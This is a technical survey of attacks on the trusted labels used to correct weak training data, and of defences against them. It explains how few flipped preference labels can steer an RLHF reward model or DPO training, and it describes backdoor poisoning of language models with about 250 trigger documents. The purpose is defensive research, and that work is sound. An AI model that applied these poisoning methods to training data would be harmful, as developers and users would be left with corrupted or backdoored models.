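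The filtering step uses no trusted labels, so nobody can attack it through them. But Guo and Yang first train the weak model on ground-truth labels, which an attacker could corrupt. Checking for consistency is also a poor way to catch errors that the weak model makes every time. If false training labels taught it that a certain kind of truck is an automobile, it could give that answer however someone phrased the question, and the method would rate the answer as highly reliable. The measured benefit of filtering also varies. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, it raised a strong model's accuracy from 78.6 to 86.1 percent, but with another combination of models and task, it lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 45.8 percent.

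Another approach gives the strong model some weakly labelled examples and has it write better labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that, under their assumptions, both this approach and training directly on the weak labels leave an error that no amount of data removes. They also describe an idealized procedure that removes the error without a trusted set for the new task, so their result does not prove that developers need one. They warn, however, that the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

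### Who could change a trusted label

The methods that do use trusted labels depend on everyone who can write or edit them. The table compares five possibilities.

| Who or what | Trusted labels within reach | Other powers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert labeller | those assigned to that person | knows the instructions and some of the examples | cannot choose the examples or alter other people's labels |
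| A contractor's staff | one worker's share, or the firm's whole share for a manager | a manager may decide who labels what | the developer may compare the firm's work with other labels |
| Someone who edits the dataset | all of them | can add, remove or replace examples | changes may show up against older copies |
| An outsider with a stolen account | whatever the account's owner can change | may also read the data and instructions | may lose access once the owner notices |
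| A model that drafts labels | every label it drafts | repeats the same error across many examples | a reviewer may reject the draft |

Cao and colleagues named insiders as a threat to FLTrust's root dataset, and research on language models makes similar assumptions. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call a malicious annotator who can change only labels arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of planting text on the web. Both papers model a compromised data supplier without documenting a real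 one.

An editor can poison a trusted set by deleting examples. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that almost all published attacks insert or replace text, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied. If an editor deletes the only example of a fire engine, the correction method has no reliable example of one, and checking the remaining labels will not reveal the attack because they are all correct.

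A model that drafts labels can introduce errors into the trusted set even if no one intends harm, because it makes ordinary mistakes and people often accept a model's suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues found. An attacker could also poison the drafting model's training data and so influence trusted labels without access to the trusted set.

### The fewest flips that change a reward model

The most detailed research on compromised labellers in this field concerns preference labels, which a person makes by reading two replies to the same prompt and marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these labels to score replies, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well.

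Kusaka and colleagues ask how few labels an annotator must flip to produce a chosen reward model. In the simpler version of their problem, a fixed network turns each reply into a list of *n* numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For comparison *i*, let φᵢ be the first reply's features minus the second's, and let *t*ᵢ be the share of annotators who prefer the first reply. The reward weights *r* that best fit the labels satisfy

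$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(r\cdot\varphi_i)\,\varphi_i=\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\,\varphi_i ,$$

where σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The labels appear only in the sum on the right. Two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount therefore produce the same reward model, and an attacker can choose the smaller set.

Suppose length is the only feature. In four comparisons, the first reply is longer by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units, and annotators preferred it each time. Flipping the first three labels lowers the sum by 3, and so does flipping only the fourth.

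Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of flips. Let *d* list the label changes in the original attack, and let *Pd* be the part of *d* that affects the sum. (*P* is the projection onto the space spanned by the features.) Any equivalent attack then costs at least

$$\frac{\lVert Pd\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pd\rVert_\infty},$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of *Pd* divided by its largest entry in absolute value. In the example, *Pd* = (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¾). The limit is 0.75/0.75 = 1, so nobody can do better than one flip.

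The researchers tested the idea on an existing attack that makes a model's replies longer by flipping 5 percent of the preference labels. They looked for smaller sets of flips in three public datasets and trained language models on the altered data. They found smaller sets only in the two larger datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20 to 30 percent |
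| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8 to 13 percent |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | none |

On the largest dataset, the largest reduction was from about 8,000 flips to about 5,600. This also weakened the attack, which made replies 27 percent longer, compared with 55 percent for the original attack. In theory, the reward model should be identical, but that result assumes that the features are fixed and that the attacker can set exact probabilities. In the experiment, the whole language model changed during training, and each label was binary.

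The failure on the smallest dataset is relevant to trusted sets. After Kusaka and colleagues put aside a fifth of it for testing, about 3,056 comparisons were left, fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model. With fewer comparisons than features, different sets of flips generally have different effects on the sum, so an attacker cannot find a smaller set with the same effect. A trusted set of a few hundred comparisons would usually also have fewer comparisons than features. An attack on it would still need few flips, since 5 percent of 500 labels is only 25.

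### Flips in offline preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a reward model. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study attacks on DPO that flip these labels. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the labels before training. They analyse a simplified, log-linear model, in which the score of each reply is a weighted sum of fixed features.

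In this model, flipping the label of comparison *i* always shifts the training gradient by the same vector *v*ᵢ, whatever the model's current parameters are. The attacker has a target set of parameters in mind, at which the honest labels give the gradient *g*. Training stops at the target if the total gradient there is zero, so the attacker needs a set *F* of flips with

$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i=-g .$$

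This turns the bilevel problem into a search for a few vectors with a given sum. The search is still NP-hard in general, and some targets cannot be reached with any set of flips.

Each *v*ᵢ has a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO that determines how strongly each label counts. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖*g*‖/2β flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, that is five. A second result takes account of the directions. If *B* is the length of the longest *v*ᵢ and μ measures how closely the most similar pair of vectors is aligned (from 0 to 1), no attack with *k* flips can succeed when

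$$\lVert g\rVert^2 > B^2\big(k+\mu k(k-1)\big).$$

With *B* = 0.2 and ‖*g*‖ = 1, the condition rules out an attack with four flips if the vectors can all point the same way (μ = 1), and one with 24 flips if they are all at right angles (μ = 0). Honest labels also make the attack harder, because *g* is the sum of the gradients of all the comparisons. If most comparisons contradict the attacker's target, *g* grows with the size of the dataset, and so does the number of flips the attacker needs.

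Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on real preference data, flipping seven of 50 labels (14 percent) in one test and ten of 401 (2.5 percent) in another. When they compared the methods on the smaller set, both found all seven flips, and the resulting model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. They had chosen the flips first and derived the target from them, so they knew that a solution existed. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that seven or ten flips are enough to reach a harmful goal chosen in advance.

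Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a stronger attacker who adds new comparisons and can write replies with any desired features. For DPO, they prove that an attack can succeed with a number of added pairs that grows in proportion to the honest dataset. The number they prove necessary falls as the honest dataset grows, and eventually becomes too small to be informative. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as showing that an attacker needs as many pairs as the theorem proves sufficient.

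Their sharpest results are for the case with no honest comparisons. The number of pairs needed then depends mainly on how far the target lies from the original model and on λ, a setting that holds the model close to its starting point. If the distance and λ are both 1, four pairs are enough to reach the target almost exactly. A few comparisons can therefore have a large effect when nothing contradicts them, as with the single trusted fire engine.

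### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested an attack that needs far less than 5 percent of the data. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at the standard ratio of data to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models in total, including some on more or less data than the standard ratio.

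The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests and added poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. They varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. The model still behaved normally when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

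A plausible reason is that the clean data never contain the trigger, so adding more clean data gives the model no evidence against the false association. Preference flips lack this advantage, because honest annotators also compare long replies with short ones and contradict the attacker's labels. That may be why the attack on reply length used thousands of flips. The finding of near-constant numbers therefore applies to backdoors and should not be assumed to hold for every false label.

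Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full sequence of later training that a commercial model goes through. They also studied only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned data.

### From the bulk data to the trusted set

These attacks all falsify the data that the model learns from, but none targets a small trusted set used to correct a larger one. A direct test would compare the damage from falsifying the same number of labels in the large dataset and in the trusted set. Until someone runs that test, the argument that false labels do more damage in the trusted set depends, for language-model training, on calculation.

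One such calculation combines the preference formula with Ren and colleagues' reweighting. Suppose 100 trusted comparisons are used to weight a much larger set of crowd comparisons, and length is again the only feature. The replies differ in length by 0.1 units in 90 of the trusted comparisons and by 1 unit in the other ten. The experts always preferred the shorter reply. At the start of training, each trusted label counts in proportion to the difference in length, so the total in favour of short replies is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 19.

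If an attacker flips the ten labels with the large differences, the total becomes 9 − 10 = −1. Reweighting then gives positive weight to crowd labels that favour the longer reply and zero weight to the rest. Ten flips are enough to reverse the direction, although 90 percent of the trusted labels are still correct, and ten would be enough whether there were 1,000 crowd comparisons or a million. The final reward model would favour long replies only slightly, because the 90 honest labels regain influence as training continues.

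People often disagree about which reply is better, so crowd-labelled preference data are likely to include many labels that support whatever the attacker wants. The attack can use reweighting to give those labels more influence.

The attackers in the table differ in how much of this they could do. Someone who edits the dataset could pick out the ten influential comparisons. An expert who labels 20 comparisons at random would get about two of those ten, and flipping all 20 labels would lower the total only from 19 to about 11. A firm that labels a random half could bring the total to about zero by flipping all its labels. An outsider with a stolen account could do as much as the account's owner. A drafting model that consistently favours long replies could reverse every label, if the reviewers accepted its drafts.

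There are also good reasons to think the leverage is lower in practice. Developers can review 500 labels much more closely than 100,000, and checking them a second time takes little extra work. Some false labels are easy to spot. A reviewer can catch a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem by working it through, and will immediately notice a reply that consists of a full stop. Inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment caught more than 90 percent of randomly falsified image labels. A false preference is harder to recognize, because an honest expert might have chosen the same reply.

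Fewer people have access to a trusted set than to a crowdsourced dataset, which lowers the chance that one of them is dishonest. But each person controls more of the labels, so a successful attack does more harm. If five experts split 500 labels equally, each controls 20 percent of them, whereas each of 1,000 crowd workers splitting 100,000 labels controls 0.1 percent.

The correction method may further reduce the leverage. ScaleBiO learns only one weight per source, so the effect of a few false replies stays roughly proportional to their number. Real reward models have thousands of features, and honest labels on related comparisons may counteract a false one in ways that the single-feature example leaves out.

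## Defences and what each one costs

A dishonest expert who labels a fifth of the trusted set has sole control over those labels. Developers can reduce that control by changing who labels what, how the correction method combines the labels, or how they check the result.

### Independent relabelling

Suppose 5 percent of the available labellers are corrupt and work together. The developer picks three labellers at random for each image and keeps the majority label. The attackers control a label only if they supply at least two of the three votes, which has a probability of

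$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95+0.05^3\approx 0.007,$$

or about 0.7 percent. In a trusted set of 500 labels they would control about four, compared with 25 if each image had one labeller. They also can't choose which four, so their chance of controlling the only fire engine is 0.7 percent too. The developer pays for three times as many labels. Five votes per image would lower the probability to about 0.1 percent, at five times the original cost.

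Honest mistakes help the attackers. If honest experts mistake 5 percent of trucks for automobiles, and corrupt ones always answer "automobile", about 2.7 percent of trucks get a false majority label. But disagreements can also expose a corrupt labeller. When the honest experts make no mistakes, about 90 percent of a corrupt labeller's false answers are outvoted two to one, and a developer who counts how often each person is outvoted would soon notice. Counting lost votes works poorly for preference labels, because honest people often disagree on them.

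The arithmetic assumes that the three votes are independent, but people who all see the same model's draft may accept the same error. Voting also fails if one person can change labels in the final file after the vote. Developers can guard against this by storing the separate votes where that person cannot alter them and recomputing the majority before each training run. If they cannot afford three votes per image, they can relabel only the most influential images, which removed about half of the added error in Franci and colleagues' tests.

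### Robust averaging

A developer can also change how the correction method combines the trusted labels. Ordinary reweighting averages their gradients. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes a safer rule for training on many machines, some of which may be malicious. The server divides the machines into batches, averages the gradients in each batch, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

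The same rule can protect a trusted set. If a developer splits 100 trusted labels into 20 groups of five, four false labels can affect at most four groups, and the other 16 still determine the median of the group averages. Suppose again that the reward model's only feature is length. The replies differ in length by 0.1 units in 96 trusted comparisons and by 3 units in the other four, and the experts always preferred the shorter reply. The total in favour of short replies is 96 × 0.1 + 4 × 3 = 21.6. Flipping the four labels with large differences lowers it to −2.4, which reverses the correction. If those four labels are in different groups, four groups average −0.52 and 16 average 0.1, so the median is still 0.1.

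*Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) compares aggregation rules by their breakdown point, the share of bad values a rule can tolerate before its result can become arbitrarily wrong. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and one half for the median. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end, and its breakdown point equals that share.

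Medians can also combine scores from several language-model graders. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the geometric median because taking the median of each score separately can miss a set of scores that look plausible individually but not together.

#### The cost to rare cases

A median discards unusual values whether they are false or correct. Suppose the trusted set contains one fire engine, and only fire engines affect a certain part of the gradient. In that part, one group has a nonzero value and the other 19 have zero, so the median is zero and even a correct label on the fire engine has no effect. Under Ren and colleagues' reweighting, all 1,000 crowd-labelled fire engines would get zero weight. To restore the signal, the developer would need fire engines in about half of the groups.

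Median-type rules can make a model ignore rare classes even when there is no attacker. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained on handwritten digits in which half of the examples came from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. With several of these rules, the model learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

Trimming values can cause errors when honest sources differ. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), auditors pool data from several sources to check whether a model treats two groups of people equally. On one dataset, with no adversary present, the share of false "fair" verdicts rose from 20 to 35 percent as the auditors trimmed more values.

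A plain average may even be the better choice against label flips. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study workers whose labels are false but who otherwise follow the training procedure. A false label produces a gradient of limited size, unlike a malicious machine, which can send an update of any size. They prove that when the honest workers' data differ enough, the mean has a smaller error bound than the leading robust rules. Robust averaging therefore makes most sense when a few trusted examples have much larger gradients than the rest, as in the reply-length example, and least sense when the trusted set covers many rare kinds of image.

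Small errors can also add up over training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule for combining gradients that uses only the current training step can leave a permanent error, because an attacker can hide a small push within the normal variation of honest gradients and repeat it at every step. False trusted labels push in much the same direction each time. They propose averaging each worker's gradients over time before combining them, which reduces the honest variation and makes a steady push easier to detect. A developer could do the same with the gradients from fixed groups of trusted labels.

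### Limits on influence

A developer can shorten unusual gradients instead of discarding them. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes the clipped mean, which scales every gradient longer than a chosen limit down to that limit and then averages the results. With a limit of 0.1 in the reply-length example, the four false labels would subtract only 0.4 from an honest total of 9.6.

If a region has only one trusted label, the developer has to limit the weights of the crowd labels, because clipping gradients does not protect the region. Clipping the gradient of the false fire engine example makes the scores smaller but leaves their signs unchanged, so the 400 wrong crowd labels still get positive weight and the 600 correct ones get none. If every weight must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, a false trusted label gives the correct crowd labels a total weight of 540 and the wrong ones 440, so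 the model still learns "truck".

This limit also restricts what a correct trusted label can do. Suppose the crowd had mislabelled 600 of the fire engines and labelled only 400 correctly. A correct trusted label could then raise the correct labels' total weight only to 440 and lower the wrong ones' only to 540, so the wrong labels would still outweigh the correct ones. In general, if the largest allowed weight is less than 1.5 times the smallest, a trusted label cannot overturn a 60 percent majority of the crowd, whether that majority is right or wrong. The limit suits a dataset whose weak labels are mostly correct in every region, but developers often build a trusted set because they doubt that their weak labels are.

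*FairMean* (2026) applies a softer limit to groups of training data held by different participants. It gives a participant with average loss *z* the weight

$$1+\kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau},$$

where κ and τ are positive settings. Participants with a high loss count more, which helps those with unusual data, but no weight can exceed 1 + κ. False labels also cause a high loss, and the cap keeps them from gaining too much from it.

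Another option is to correct a region only when it contains several trusted examples. With three per region, one flip cannot reverse the weights. Withstanding five flips takes 11 examples per region, so a trusted set of 500 could cover only 45 regions. Different people should label the examples in each region, since otherwise one dishonest labeller might control all of them. Regions with too few examples would keep their uncorrected crowd labels.

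Regularization limits influence less directly. L2 regularization, a common form, penalizes large parameters, which makes the model less sensitive to any single training example. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) found that L2 regularization partly mitigates attacks on the training data. Earlier studies kept the penalty's strength fixed during an attack, which made models look more vulnerable than they were. If the developer retunes the penalty after the attack, its strength rises with the share of poisoned data. But the tuning relies on a small validation set that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume is clean. If an attacker falsified that set, the tuning could favour a penalty weak enough for the model to fit the false labels.

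### Comparison with other models and other people

A developer can train a second model on the uncorrected weak labels and list the examples on which the two models disagree. In the fire-engine example, the uncorrected model answers "truck" and the model corrected with the false label answers "automobile", so all 1,000 images would appear on the list. The developer could then find the problem by tracing them back to the one trusted label responsible. The extra training takes much less compute than reweighting. But a correction is supposed to change some answers, so an expert has to separate good changes from bad ones, as in DUTI's review.

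This comparison fails when the false trusted label agrees with the crowd's mistake, because both models give the same wrong answer. To find that error, the developer needs outside information, such as a second trusted set with separate labellers, editors and storage. The developer can run the correction once with each set and investigate where the results differ.

The second team could label the same images or new ones. Labelling the same images reveals false labels, but not that an editor has deleted the only image of a fire engine. A new random sample can reveal such gaps, but it may miss rare cases. If one kind of image makes up 0.2 percent of the data, a random sample of 500 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

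Having two teams each label a full trusted set doubles the number of labels the developer pays for. Splitting an existing set of 500 examples between the teams avoids the extra cost, but each team then labels only 250.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes up to a certain number of labels. Researchers developed the two main approaches for ordinary training data.

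#### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the voting scheme that Gosch and colleagues later used on citation networks. They train one model on each group of labels, and the models vote on the answer. They assign images to groups without looking at the labels, so a label flip can change only one vote. If 850 of 1,000 models vote "truck" and 100 vote "automobile", 374 flips cannot change the result, because each flip moves at most one vote from "truck" to "automobile".

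All the models share features learned from the unlabelled images, which compensates for the small number of labels in each group. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Groups | Labels per group | Accuracy without an attack | Flips that at least half of the test images provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 89.02% | 392 |

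The guarantee can never exceed half the number of groups. It also assumes the images are genuine. To cover attackers who can insert and delete images, Levine and Feizi had to give up the shared features. With 50 groups, the guarantee then covered only nine insertions or deletions for half of the test images, and accuracy fell to 70.16 percent.

The standard proof assumes the worst case, that one flipped label always changes a group's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model withstands. On CIFAR-10 with strong regularization, this gave a median guarantee of 219 flips for ten groups, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. A few well-regularized models can therefore be safer than many fragile ones, which matters when the trusted set is too small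 to split many times. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Voting also helped protect language models trained on preference data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10 percent of the preference data to promote a chosen subject. The attack succeeded in 9 to 47 percent of cases against a single model with about a billion parameters, and in at most 3 percent against 20 models that voted on each token. This result is encouraging because, as Kusaka and colleagues note, earlier experiments had found that existing defences gave limited protection against preference flips. However, the developer has to run all 20 models to produce every reply.

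#### Randomized smoothing

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to the labels on purpose. Imagine flipping each training label at random with probability *q*, training a model, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the one that most of the models give. Two sets of labels that differ in only a few places look much alike after so much random flipping, so a large majority for one answer cannot disappear because of a few deliberate flips. If a share *p* of the models agrees, the answer is safe against *r* flips as long as

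$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

With *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.99, the formula guarantees safety against four flips, and a more precise calculation certifies about twice as many. More noise raises the guarantee for a given majority, but it also tends to shrink the majority.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of models by using a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, which lets them calculate a bound on the majority vote directly. In a test with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99 percent of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 label flips each. The smoothed classifier provably got 81.3 percent right under the same attack. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, it was 94.5 percent accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1 percent for the undefended model.

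#### What a guarantee covers

Most of these guarantees treat each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose new flips for every test image, but a real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated both cases on a citation network with 20 known labels. When the attacker could pick four flips for each prediction separately, no prediction was safe in any of the graph networks they compared. But any one set of four flips left more than 40 percent of the predictions unchanged. Their exact method handles at most a few hundred labels, which is too few for most training sets but about the right size for a trusted set.

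### Whether the guarantees extend to a trusted set

A developer might split 50,000 weak labels into groups, correct each group with the same trusted set, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. This would protect against flipped weak labels but not against flipped trusted ones, because a single false trusted label could change every model's prediction.

A developer can solve this problem by splitting the trusted labels instead. Gosch and colleagues prove a general version of the voting theorem in which all the models share the data known to be clean, and each gets a separate part of the data an attacker might have changed. The proof allows any deterministic training procedure, so it should also cover weak-label correction. For example, a developer could divide 500 trusted labels into 20 groups of 25 and train 20 models, each on all the weak labels but corrected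 with a different group. If 16 models predict "truck" and four predict "automobile", an attacker who flips any five trusted labels cannot change the result.

This version assumes that no one has tampered with the weak labels, though they may contain ordinary errors. To protect against both kinds of flip, the developer has to split both collections, which leaves each model with 2,500 weak labels and 25 trusted ones. Groups this small can make the models much less accurate, as they did on the citation network Cora-ML.

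Randomized smoothing is harder to apply here. Reweighting replaces negative scores with zero, so the final prediction is not a weighted sum of the trusted labels. The shortcut for linear classifiers therefore does not apply, and the developer would have to repeat the whole correction for many noisy versions of the trusted set, getting an estimate that holds with high probability instead of an exact guarantee.

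None of these papers tests its guarantee on weak-label correction, and no guarantee could protect the region with one trusted fire engine. Its label can correct the crowd's mistakes only if the prediction for fire engines depends on it, and then flipping the label changes the prediction. With 20 groups, 19 of the models have no trusted fire engine and would outvote the one that does. To get both correction and protection, a developer has to collect more evidence about fire engines.

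### Auditing by influence scores

Influence scores can show where to look for that evidence. A standard version, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a test example *v* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more:

$$I(z,v)=-\nabla\ell(v)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Both gradients come from the trained model, and *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves around the model's parameters. Without *H*, this is the dot product that Ren and colleagues use for reweighting.

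The developer can calculate what share of each weak example's score comes from each trusted label, ignoring signs, and rank the trusted labels by their total shares. With 50,000 weak examples and 500 trusted labels, the average total is 100. The single trusted fire engine accounts for the whole score of 1,000 weak examples, so its total is 1,000. It would rank near the top whether its label is true or false, and an expert can then check it. Shares are more useful here than absolute sizes because the gradient of a false label shrinks once the model has learned to agree with it.

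A dishonest person who trains the model can manipulate influence scores without changing the data. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, searched for parameters close to the honest ones that would give a chosen training example the highest influence of all. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 64 percent of the 50 examples they tried while accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points, and for 90 percent if they accepted a drop of 5.7 points. They also proved that no choice of model can give certain examples the highest influence.

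People who supply data can also raise their data's influence scores without access to the model's internals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) study a system that pays contributors according to the influence of their data. The attacker makes barely visible changes to the inputs so that the model predicts them badly, since unusual examples tend to have high influence. These changes raised the attacker's payment to between 185 and 643 percent of the original amount.

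Both attacks raise the scores of chosen examples. Neither study tried to hide a false label, but if an auditor checks only the top 50 trusted labels, an attacker could fill those 50 places with correctly labelled decoys and push the false labels below the cutoff. An attacker who can change only labels cannot use either attack. As a precaution, someone other than the original trainer should compute the scores on a separately trained model. The developer can also use a ranking based only on the inputs, as Franci and colleagues did.

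### Which defence suits which threat

If the errors are random, it helps to collect more labels in each region and, where the budget allows, to take a majority vote among three people. Random errors mostly cancel out in a plain average, and the symmetric losses that Ghosh and Lan studied reduce their effect further. Medians and voting among many models are poor choices here because they suppress rare cases, and there may be no attacker to defend against.

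One dishonest labeller cannot outvote two honest ones, so labels from three different people for each image are the best protection if the honest labellers rarely make the same mistake. If each image has only one label, the developer should group the labels by labeller instead of at random before taking a median or a vote across the groups. If five experts label 100 images each and one of them falsifies every label, 20 random groups of 25 would each contain about five false labels, and every model trained on a group could go wrong. With one group per expert, the dishonest expert has only one vote out of five. Rare images still need a second labeller, because only one of the five groups may contain them.

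Someone who controls the whole trusted set can falsify every label and every group, so medians, certified voting and minimum numbers of examples per region offer no protection. An outside expert can still use influence scores to find the labels that matter most, but has to store the new answers where the attacker cannot change them. A cap on the weights limits the damage where the crowd is mostly right, and comparing the corrected model with the uncorrected one shows what the correction has changed. To find out which model is right, the developer needs a second trusted set from people who do not answer to whoever controls the first. Where most of the weak data are clean, Meta-Sift might supply a provisional second set, though that set could lack rare cases. SAGE would not help, because it depends on verified examples itself.
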